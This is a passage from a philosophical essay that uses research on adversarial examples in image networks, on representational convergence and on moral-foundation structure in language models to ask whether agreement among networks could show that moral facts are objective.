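2. Choose a wrong class for each photograph, such as "cat" for a picture of a dog.
3. Change the pixels very slightly until the network classifies the picture as the wrong class.
4. Label the altered picture with the wrong class. To a person, the new collection looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the new collection alone.
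6. Test it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The table gives the accuracy of the final networks on two collections.

| Training data | CIFAR-10 (%) | Restricted ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered, same wrong class for every picture of a kind | 43.7 | 64.4 |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so guessing would score 10 per cent. A network that learned only from what we can see would gain almost nothing from random labels. In the last version it would do worse than guess, because every picture of a dog in its training data had the same wrong label. The networks scored well above that, so they must have learned mostly from changes that people can't see. (A replication found that a small part of the score in the random version came from visible features that leaked through.)

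Other networks learned these patterns too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five other architectures on the pictures from the last version. The architectures that learned most from them were also the ones most often fooled by alterations aimed at the original network, which suggests that networks of different designs rely on similar invisible features. In Goodman's terms, "looks like a dog" and "has the fine pattern that goes with dogs" both fit the training photographs and project successfully to new ones, so accuracy alone does not favor the predicate we would choose.

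### What later experiments found

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same data with different tasks. One task was predicting labels. The other three needed no labels and consisted of matching two altered copies of a picture, filling in hidden patches, and removing added noise. They fitted a linear probe to each network's representations. On a version of CIFAR-10 that contained only robust features, the networks reached at least 79 per cent of their accuracy on the original pictures, whatever the training task. With only non-robust features, this fell to 31 per cent for the worst task. Adversarial examples transferred well between three network designs trained on labels, but badly between networks trained on different tasks, even when those networks had the same design.

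They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The results do show that networks of different designs can agree on a feature under one way of training without agreeing on it under others. The results are weaker evidence that the features are unreal, because a faint pattern that separates dogs from cats helps a network predict labels but may not help it fill in a hidden patch of an image.

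Changing the conditions has a similar effect. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues repeated the 2019 experiment on five sets of medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026). Networks that had only non-robust features to learn from scored 59 per cent on tissue slides, against 11 for guessing, and 82 per cent on chest images for pneumonia, against 50 for guessing. When the researchers blurred the test images, added noise or changed the contrast, these networks did only slightly better than guessing on every set except pneumonia. Training that discourages non-robust features lowered accuracy on ordinary tissue slides from 89 to 76 per cent but raised it on corrupted ones from 25 to 46. So these features project well to new images made under the same conditions but usually badly beyond them. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead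 networks even without corruption or an attacker, since robust networks beat ordinary ones on some unaltered photographs.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate two kinds of adversarial example in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They trained four more copies of an attacked network from different random starts, and checked whether alterations that fooled the original also changed the copies' answers. Larger alterations mostly did. Many small ones did not, and the researchers call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a single network. After slight cropping, rotation and recolouring, ordinary adversarial pictures kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time. Pictures designed to fool only one network kept it 4 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of them went back to the correct label. Comparing networks is therefore a good way to find flaws peculiar to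 one network.

Comparing networks is less good at exposing accidents that all of them share. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest one such accident in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. A network can represent more features than it has units by letting their patterns of activity overlap, which is called *superposition*. The overlap usually does little harm, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. Fifty features that each add an unnoticeable 0.02 to the signal for "gibbon" add 1 in total. In small artificial networks, increasing superposition made attacks more damaging, and training against attacks reduced superposition. In a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could test only the second effect, and only with an indirect measure. If they are right, the invisible patterns are partly a by-product of how networks store useful features, and networks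 that store similar features in similar ways could share it.

### Signal, noise or artefact

Buckner adds artefacts as a third kind of pattern, besides signal, which reflects the thing we want to know about, and random noise. An artefact can help prediction, which noise cannot, but it differs from signal in owing much of its character to the method of processing. People debating whether adversarial examples are bugs or features tend to assume that every pattern is either signal or noise.

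One of his examples is a lens flare in a photograph, which shows where the light source is and how strong it is, though its shape and colour come largely from the lens. A more exact case is the *Gibbs phenomenon*. If you approximate a signal that jumps suddenly from −1 to 1 by adding together smooth waves, the approximation overshoots to about 1.18 just after the jump. Adding more waves squeezes the overshoot closer to the jump, but the peak stays at about 1.18. It is no mistake to use the overshoot to locate the jump, which it does very reliably, even though it misrepresents the signal's value there.

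Buckner doesn't conclude that a feature is an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to us, and those contrasts matter in courtship. He also thinks that what counts as an artefact depends on our purpose. Lens flares aren't artefacts to a film director who wants them in a scene.

Buckner proposes two tests. *Triangulation* means applying many methods to the same data and trusting a feature more if they all find it, as sociologists do when they ask one question in several kinds of survey. *Intervention* means changing the feature and seeing whether anything else changes. Buckner once lived near a forest where flickering sunlight gave him migraines, so the jagged pattern he saw at their onset reliably predicted that he was in that forest. But taking medicine for the pattern would not have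 changed the trees.

Non-robust features pass triangulation if the methods differ only in architecture, but fail if the methods also differ in training task, so the result depends on what we choose to vary. Buckner partly anticipated this when he noted that we won't know which settings to change until we know which ones produce which features. Different methods can also agree because they share a source of artifacts, just as cameras of different makes all produce lens flares. And a single instrument can detect something real that the others miss, as a bird's eye does with plumage. So triangulation alone can't settle whether a feature is real.

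Intervention can give stronger evidence than agreement between networks, but only if it changes the object itself and not just a picture of it. Changing the invisible pattern in a photograph of a dog changes a network's answer but doesn't turn the dog into a cat, and neither would painting out the dog's ears. Buckner gives a better example, protein folding, which networks may predict from complicated patterns spread along the whole molecule. If chemists could use such a pattern to make a protein fold in a chosen way, that would be strong evidence that the pattern is more than an artefact.

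### Whether all good learners converge

Some researchers expect much broader agreement than the image experiments found. John Wentworth, who works on AI safety, argues that the world contains *natural abstractions*, summaries that a wide range of learners will discover. A litre of gas contains more than 10²² molecules, but its effects at a distance depend almost entirely on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. Any learner that has to predict those effects with limited memory will therefore do well to store those quantities and ignore the rest.

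This gives Lewis's idea of natural properties a role in explaining what learners do. It also seems to favour green over grue, since a stone's colour determines what light reaches distant observers. But like the appeal to chromium, it assumes that stones will reflect light the same way after t.

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which holds that as networks improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data. They measured whether different networks place the same items close together. Better image networks resembled each other more, and language models, when given captions, also resembled image networks more as they improved. But the highest similarity scores between language and image networks were about 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the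 gap was noise or a real difference. They suggested several causes of convergence, including the need to solve many tasks and a bias towards simple functions.

Later work gives the hypothesis mixed support. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues translated between the representations of text models with different designs and training data, without using any matched examples. That would be hard to explain if the representations had little structure in common. In 2026 Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić argued that common measures of similarity rise with network size. After they corrected for this, most of the overall convergence disappeared, but the networks still tended to place the same items near each other.

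Two large networks can get a high similarity score on linear centred kernel alignment, a popular measure, even when they share nothing. If two networks each assign d random numbers to every one of n pictures, with no relation between them, their expected score is roughly d/(n + d). With 1,000 pictures, that is about 0.09 when d is 100 and 0.8 when d is 4,000.

### Moral foundations in language models

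Three studies from 2026 look for shared moral structure inside language models. All three use *Moral Foundations Theory*, which holds that human moral judgement rests on several distinct concerns. These are usually listed with their violations: care and harm, fairness and cheating, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, sanctity and degradation.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) examined 14 models from four families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For each moral foundation, they averaged a model's internal activity over scenarios about that foundation and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. They then checked whether the resulting direction picked out Reddit posts that people had labelled with the same foundation, giving the model only the text. They report that the models distinguish the foundations in a way that matches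 human judgements, and that this structure comes from pretraining. Pushing a model's activity along one of the directions also shifted its moral answers predictably. This intervention changes the network, not the acts it judges, so it shows that the model uses the direction but leaves open what the direction tracks.

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a separate linear probe for each of six foundations, the sixth being liberty, to tell sentences about that foundation from matched neutral sentences. He then compared the probes' directions by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The average between foundations was 0.26, against 0.013 for a matched set of non-moral concepts, so the foundations had something in common but remained distinct. The pattern appeared in two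 architectures and in a larger model, but all three models came from one laboratory and were trained on comparable text. Reblitz-Richardson also allows that the shared component may reflect emotional charge rather than morality.

Li, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, asked whether models separate the good side of each moral foundation from the bad. They used 251,334 human judgements of everyday acts and tested 23 models from four families, with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. For each side of a foundation, they averaged a model's activity over the most typical acts, then measured the cosine similarity between the two averages. The similarity should be negative if a model treats virtue and vice as opposites.

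| Foundation | Average similarity | Models with a positive similarity (of 23) |
|---|---|---|
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 |
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 |

Only two models, one of them a variant of the other, gave a negative number for every foundation. The models also only weakly reflected people's sense that killing is a more typical harm than slapping. Across all models and categories, the correlation with people's ratings averaged 0.37 even in the best layer, and never exceeded 0.55.

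These findings are compatible with those of Yu and colleagues, because telling authority from care is a different task from telling respect for authority from defiance. Obeying a manager and insulting one both involve managers, so a network that organises acts mainly by topic will place them close together. This would also explain how 21 models from several developers could share an arrangement that does not follow the distinction people draw.

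The models may still have the distinction, since similar averages can hide a smaller difference that the models use. Linear probes, which could find such a difference, predicted the human ratings poorly. But each rating came from a single worker, so some of what the probes missed was probably individual quirks.

Models can also agree on answers without sharing the underlying feature. When Li, Teng and colleagues trained four models to give the answers people preferred, accuracy on moral judgements rose quickly to about 70 to 78 per cent, but the match between the models' internal arrangement of acts and the human one hardly changed.

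### Why the networks are not independent witnesses

Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that what it says is true. Comparing language models can be a little like this, because developers train them on many of the same public web pages, encyclopaedias, books and forums, and train some new models on the output of older ones. A mistake common in those sources will reach most of the models, whatever their architecture.

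Even a small chance that shared training text determines what networks learn can greatly weaken the evidence from their agreement. Suppose two features fit the data, we think them equally likely to be the right one, and each network has a 70 per cent chance of learning the right one. If ten independent networks all learn the same feature, the odds that it is the right one are (0.7/0.3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that something in the shared training text determines which feature all ten learn, with the same 70 per cent chance that it is the right one. The probability that all ten learn the right feature is then 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.095, and the probability that all ten learn the wrong one is about 0.030. The odds fall to about 3 to 1, and adding more networks that agree would lower them further, towards 7 to 3.

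Language models share more than training text. Nearly all current ones learn to predict the next word by gradient descent and belong to one broad family of architectures. Li, Wang and colleagues found that a shared training task alone can make image networks of different designs agree on features that other tasks don't support.

### A comparison that varies the data

A better comparison would vary the training data, the architecture and the training task separately. For a moral concept, researchers could assemble three bodies of text from societies with different histories, perhaps in English, Arabic and Chinese, and remove from each any passages translated or quoted from the other two. They could then train two architectures on each body of text, using two training tasks for each architecture. Networks that differ only in their random seed can project different rules, so each combination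 would need several runs. Five runs per combination would make 60, which is affordable only for small models.

The researchers should then write down the rival predicates and test the networks on acts about which the rivals disagree, to make sure that cue words aren't doing the work. The pattern of agreement would point to different sources for a feature:

| Networks that share the feature | Most likely source |
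|---|---|
| Only some runs of one combination | Chance in training |
| One architecture, whatever the text | The architecture's inductive bias |
| Both architectures, but only on one body of text | Something peculiar to that text |
| Both architectures and every text, but only one task | The training task |
| All of them | The acts themselves, or something that every text and method has in common |

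None of the three studies of moral foundations did this. Reblitz-Richardson varied the models' architecture and size while keeping the training text comparable, which is a sound way to detect the effect of design but not of text. Yu and colleagues included models from both Western and Chinese developers, which is an improvement, but the developers' choices of text, design and later training all differ. If such models disagree, we can't tell which difference is responsible, and if they agree, we don't know how much of their text was the same.

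The last row of the table leaves two explanations open. Adding languages would narrow the second but not rule it out, because humans would still have written all the texts and might share a blind spot. For Goodman's original predicates, adding languages would help no more than adding cities did.

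## Independence from architecture and independence from anyone's attitudes

Suppose researchers vary the training text, the architecture and the training task, and every network learns the same way of sorting acts into wrong and not wrong. People would probably say that the networks had found something objective. They might mean that the classification doesn't depend on how a network is designed, or that the acts classified as wrong would be wrong whatever anyone thought of them. An experiment can test the first claim, but the second concerns what makes a moral judgement true, and it's much less clear what an experiment could tell us about that.

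### Two definitions

Moral realists such as Russ Shafer-Landau hold that moral facts are *stance-independent*. Hopster (2017), in *Two Accounts of Moral Objectivity*, compares them in this respect to the Earth's path around the sun. Cuneo, in *Moral Stance-Independence*, defines a stance as an attitude that somebody has or would have in other circumstances. On this definition, a fact is stance-independent if we can fully describe what it consists in without mentioning any stance.

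The definition concerns what a fact consists in, not how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* gives the example of cars, which people with minds design and build but which are not subjective things. Because the definition includes the words "would have", it also covers hypothetical stances. Suppose an act's wrongness consists in the fact that calm, well-informed judges would condemn it. The act would still be wrong if every living person approved of it, but its wrongness would not be stance-independent, because it would consist in the stance of those imagined judges.

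A classification is *architecture-independent* over a range of designs if networks of all those designs usually learn it from the same data and extend it to new cases in the same way. This comes in degrees, because the range can be narrow (three kinds of image network) or wide. It is different from independence of the data and of the random seed. Yang and Park's networks shared an architecture and a training set but projected different rules because their seeds differed.

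### Four cases

A classification can have either kind of independence without the other.

| Classification | Do networks of different designs learn it? | Is it correct whatever anyone thinks? |
|---|---|---|
| Being gold | Yes | Yes |
| Being spelled correctly in English | Yes | No |
| A rule too complex for most designs | No | Yes |
| A cue that one network uses | No | No |

A sample is gold if its atoms have 79 protons, whatever anyone thinks about it. Heated atoms of each element give off light of characteristic wavelengths, so networks of almost any design could learn to recognise gold from measurements of that light.

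Any capable network trained on English text learns that "receive" is right and "recieve" is wrong. But "receive" is right only because readers, teachers and dictionary editors accept it. Eighteenth-century writers often ended "public" with a k, and this became a mistake when people stopped accepting it. A network trained only on books from 1750 would learn the older spelling, so the spelling a network learns depends on its training data and not on its architecture.

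In the third case, a machine reads a string of sixty 0s and 1s and turns on a light if the number of 1s in thirty particular positions is odd. The wiring fixes the rule, whatever people think of it. There are about 10¹⁷ ways to choose thirty positions out of sixty, and a guess that gets 29 of the thirty right still predicts the light no better than a coin toss. An ordinary network that learns by small improvements will almost certainly fail, because partly correct guesses give it nothing to improve on. A program designed to solve equations in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0 would need only sixty well-chosen examples, because each example gives one equation and there are sixty unknowns.

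The last case is the blind spots that Crawford and colleagues found in individual image networks. Suppose one network classifies a group of altered pictures as "gibbon", while copies trained from other random starts do not. Only that network's response unites the pictures. Calling this response an attitude is a stretch, but the grouping depends on it as correct spelling depends on people's acceptance.

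Even if every network learned a moral concept, their agreement would not show whether the concept depends on people's attitudes. Networks could all learn to identify gold, which is gold whatever anyone thinks, and they could all learn correct spelling, which depends on what people accept. If most network designs failed to learn a moral concept, it could still be independent of anyone's attitudes, as the rule that controls a light can be even when most designs fail to learn it.

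### Nozick on invariance

Some philosophers have proposed standards of objectivity that require more than agreement but can be easier to meet than stance-independence. Robert Nozick's *Invariances* (2001) starts from three marks of an objective fact: we can reach it from different angles, we can agree about it, and it holds independently of our beliefs, desires and observations. Nozick thought a fact has these marks because it stays the same under certain transformations, as a bottle keeps its shape when we turn it round.

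Nozick ties objectivity to invariance under transformations, and changing a network's design is one such transformation. By his standard, a moral concept that survived this change would have some objectivity, and one that also survived changes of training text, random seed and wording would have more. Researchers can measure whether a concept survives each of these changes.

Colin McGinn, reviewing the book in The New York Review of Books, thought that invariance had nothing essential to do with objectivity. Moving a bottle changes its position but not its shape, yet its position is just as objective. Denting the bottle without moving it changes its shape but not its position. His thoughts may stay the same while he walks around a room, but that doesn't make his mind objective and his body subjective.

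We can keep Nozick's idea despite these examples if we specify which transformation is relevant to each doubt. Varying the architecture can test whether a feature is a quirk of one kind of network. To test whether wrongness depends on human attitudes, we need to vary the attitudes, because changing the architecture leaves those in the training text the same.

### Wright on disagreement

Crispin Wright proposed a test called Cognitive Command in *Truth and Objectivity* (1992). Wright (1995), in *Truth in Ethics*, explains it with cameras. If two photographs represent the same scene in incompatible ways, at least one camera was faulty or somebody misused it. So if our moral judgements represent moral facts as photographs represent scenes, every moral disagreement that isn't due to vagueness must involve a fault in how somebody reached their view. Wright doubts that every such disagreement does.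 Many disputes come from ignorance or prejudice, but he thinks people might disagree about sexual morality, the status of animals or mercy-killing without any such fault.

A learned moral concept would meet this test if we could trace every disagreement between networks to a fault that we could recognise without first deciding which verdict was right. Sometimes we can. If one network condemns a harmless act because the description contains the word "killing", we can find the shortcut by rewording the description. But if one network learned from a society that permits mercy killing and the other from a society that forbids it, each may have reproduced its text perfectly, and then their disagreement would not come from a fault in either network.

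Critics have raised two objections to the test. Wright (1994), in *Realism, Pure and Simple?*, responds to Timothy Williamson's charge that it is trivial because any subject whose statements can be true or false would pass. If one of two people must be mistaken, one can always call the mistake itself a fault. The second objection concerns disagreements in which nobody is at fault, which people often think occur over food or jokes. Wright (2021), in *Alethic Pluralism, Deflationism, and Faultless Disagreement*, reports that most theorists have come to reject the idea of such disagreements as incoherent. If they are right, even disputes about jokes pass the test, and passing would show little about morality.

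Wright also requires that facts explain something besides our beliefs about them. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes the pond is frozen, but it also explains why the goldfish gather near the bottom, why a walker slips and why a thermometer on the surface reads zero. He can't think of anything comparable that an obligation explains unless somebody recognises the obligation first. The output of a network trained on people's labels to detect wrongness doesn't meet the requirement as the thermometer reading does, because the network responds to what people believe about wrongness.

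Wright suggests that a moral claim could be true in the sense of being *superassertible*, meaning that someone can justify it and the justification would survive any amount of further information and reflection. A learned concept could come close to this, and we would have evidence that it did if its verdicts stayed the same as testers added relevant facts and arguments. The models that van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the same story was told from another point of view, which is not encouraging.

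### Colour as a model

Colours offer a third standard. A property is *response-dependent* if having it consists in producing a certain response in certain subjects under certain conditions. On this account, something is red if it would look red to people with normal sight in ordinary daylight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Response-Dependence* warns against describing the conditions as "whatever it takes to get it right". Even roundness would then count as response-dependent, since a shape is round if and only if perfect detectors of roundness would judge it round.

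Response-dependence leaves room for mistakes, as McDowell noted of colours, and can even allow colours to stay the same when our responses change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* gives Peter Railton's formula, on which a thing is red if it gives the impression of redness to normal humans *as they actually are*. If an operation made grass look red to everyone tomorrow, grass would still be green, because the formula refers to our eyes as they are now.

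It is hard to give a similar formula for "wrong". Simon Blackburn observes that if everybody came to think it permissible to maltreat animals, this would not make it permissible, but would only mean that everybody had deteriorated. A formula that referred to our present responses would give the result he wants, but it would also make our present moral mistakes correct by definition, and people in 1750 could have used the same formula for theirs. Wright finds a further difficulty in choosing the judges. We can describe good light and normal sight without saying which things are red, but a good judge of whether a remark was culpably insensitive must have sound moral principles, and we can't say which principles are sound without relying on moral facts.

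A network trained on people's verdicts could still meet this standard more easily than the other two, provided we describe the judges in non-moral terms. Researchers could choose judges who know the facts, are in no hurry and have nothing at stake, collect their verdicts on kinds of act absent from the training data, and check whether the network predicts those verdicts.

Even a perfect match with the judges' verdicts would not settle whether those verdicts make acts right or wrong or merely reflect what the acts already are. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates and Euthyphro agree that the gods love all pious acts and no others. Euthyphro thinks the acts are pious because the gods love them, and Socrates thinks the gods love them because they are pious. *Response-Dependent Realism* counts theories like Euthyphro's, on which moral facts depend on someone's responses, as realist on a modest definition,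 which requires only that moral judgements can be true or false. So a philosopher could be a realist in this sense about a response-dependent moral concept and still deny that it is stance-independent.

### What each theory of ethics would conclude

Suppose, then, that networks of every design learn the same moral concept and extend it to new acts as careful people do.

Naturalist realists have the most reason to take this as evidence. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Peter Railton on Moral Learning and Metaethics in AI Systems* (2020), Railton says that value enters the world with creatures to whom something matters, so a universe of rocks would contain none. Researchers have learned that company, exercise and nest-building matter to rats, and this depends on the minds of rats but not on anyone's opinion of them. Railton's *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) suggests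 that general-purpose learners might extract the ethically relevant structure of situations from human interaction, much as language programs learn grammar that nobody programmed into them. If such structure exists, learners with different designs ought to find it.

Railton also recalls that when he was young, most straight people knew few openly gay people, so they could believe "all kinds of things" about them. He calls this operating on a bad dataset. Every network trained on the writing of that time might have learned the same prejudice. For a naturalist, then, agreement among networks counts for more if they learned how acts affect people's lives, and not only what people said about the acts.

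Nonnaturalists usually deny that moral facts cause anything, so they need another way to link those facts to the networks' agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes one that some realists use against the objection that evolution shaped our moral beliefs without regard to their truth. If cooperation really is valuable, and evolution favoured creatures who valued it, the match between belief and truth is no coincidence. A nonnaturalist could say the same of networks trained on the writing of cooperative creatures. But the premise that cooperation is valuable comes from moral reflection, and the networks' agreement gives it no further support.

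The two kinds of realist may disagree less than they seem to. Railton reports that he and Derek Parfit, a leading nonnaturalist, agreed about which natural features make pain bad but disagreed about whether the concept "bad" reduces to natural concepts. Someone with Parfit's view could accept that networks had found the features that make acts wrong and still deny that wrongness is a scientific concept.

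Constructivists hold that moral truths depend on our attitudes, so for them the finding could not show stance-independence. Sharon Street, whose version Hopster develops, would probably treat it as evidence about which values people share. Hopster proposes that constructivists instead understand objectivity as *standpoint-invariance*, which means that a judgement is objective if it holds from every evaluative standpoint, including that of someone who values torture. We can't learn about standpoints missing from human text by comparing networks trained on it, even if their architectures differ. It would be better evidence if agents with very different goals all arrived at one norm, though they would still be only a sample of the possible standpoints.

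Objectivity might also vary from one moral judgement to another. Hopster cites a 2013 study by Jennifer Wright and colleagues in which most people classed both first-trimester abortion and robbing a bank to pay for a holiday as moral issues. Participants treated abortion as objective in only 15 per cent of cases, compared with 60 to 85 per cent for the robbery. Networks might agree about robbery and disagree about abortion, and a constructivist could accept that pattern.

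Expressivists think that a person who calls an act wrong is expressing an attitude rather than reporting a fact. They would see the finding as evidence that our attitudes follow a pattern, which is compatible with their theory. They don't have to say that cruelty would be fine if we all approved of it. The expressivist Blackburn, for example, condemns an imagined society in his remark about maltreating animals. For him, "cruelty would be wrong whatever anyone thought" is itself a moral judgement, and we decide whether to accept it by thinking about cruelty rather than by experimenting on networks.

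Error theorists can compare wrongness to phlogiston, a nonexistent substance that eighteenth-century chemists used to explain burning. Networks of any architecture trained on the chemists' books could learn to identify the materials that the chemists thought contained a lot of it. Error theorists expect networks to learn to apply "wrong" in the same way, so the networks' success gives them no reason to change their minds.

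If some moral claims meet the standards of moral discussion and others do not, though, Wright would ask her why moral truth is not just a matter of meeting those standards. If networks reliably extended the standards to new cases, that would show that the standards are definite enough for the question to matter. She can reply that chemists also had standards for claims about phlogiston, which does not exist, and that calling a moral claim true implies more than that moral terms are used consistently.

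### Whether agreement is a sign of stance-independence

Defenders of a learned moral concept can argue that stance-independence would lead us to expect architecture-independence, which is a better argument than claiming that the two are the same. If acts are wrong whatever anyone thinks, every learner can detect their wrongness, and networks of different designs should converge on it. When they do, stance-independence has made a successful prediction.

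How strongly a successful prediction supports a theory depends on whether the rival theory also predicted it. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the finding if the theory is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Multiplying the odds we gave the theory beforehand by this ratio gives the new odds. Here the rival is the view that there are no stance-independent moral facts and that the networks absorbed a set of attitudes from shared human text. The table uses invented figures and starts from odds of 1 to 4 for the theory, a probability of 20 per cent.

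| What the networks learn from | Chance of agreement if there are stance-independent moral facts | Chance of agreement if there are only shared attitudes | Likelihood ratio | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same human text | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Dealing with each other, with no moral text | 0.3 | 0.03 | 10 | 71% |

When the training text is shared, the rival hypothesis predicts agreement just as well, for the same reason that it predicts agreement about spelling, so the finding doesn't change the probability. Even if agreement had only a 0.8 chance under the rival hypothesis, the probability would rise to at most 22 per cent.

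In the second row, agents learn by living together in a simulated world and never read any moral opinions. Agreement is unlikely on either theory, since real moral facts might be as hard to learn as the rule for the light. But it is ten times less likely if our moral concept comes only from human attitudes, which these agents never encountered. If the agents failed to agree, the probability that there are real moral facts would fall only to about 15 per cent.

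A realist may object to the first row's treatment of human text as a rival to moral facts, since those facts could reach the networks through the text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar dispute about people. Critics say that, given our upbringing and culture, we would have the same moral beliefs whether or not there were moral facts. Some realists answer that anyone who thinks their own moral belief is justified must think they are sensitive to the relevant fact, so that the fact partly explains the belief. If so, people wrote that slavery is wrong partly because it is wrong. That may be true, but then the evidence for the moral fact lies in how people came to condemn slavery, and the networks' agreement shows only that they were all trained on what people wrote.

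The second row also leaves out another rival explanation. Nozick thought that the function of ethics is to coordinate our actions for mutual benefit. Agents that need each other's help may all develop rules against cheating, whether or not cheating is wrong, because cheats lose their partners. If this explanation also gives the agents' agreement a probability of 0.3, the likelihood ratio against it is 1, and the agreement supports neither theory over the other.

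Railton would probably deny that it is a rival. In the interview he says that strategies that benefit all parties have a justification that isn't tied to any one person's interests, and he gives them as an example of more justified solutions. For a naturalist like him, agents that discovered such strategies would have discovered part of morality. An error theorist could accept all the same experimental results and say the agents had discovered only what benefits them. The two would put different figures in the table, and repeating the experiment with more architectures would not bring the figures closer.
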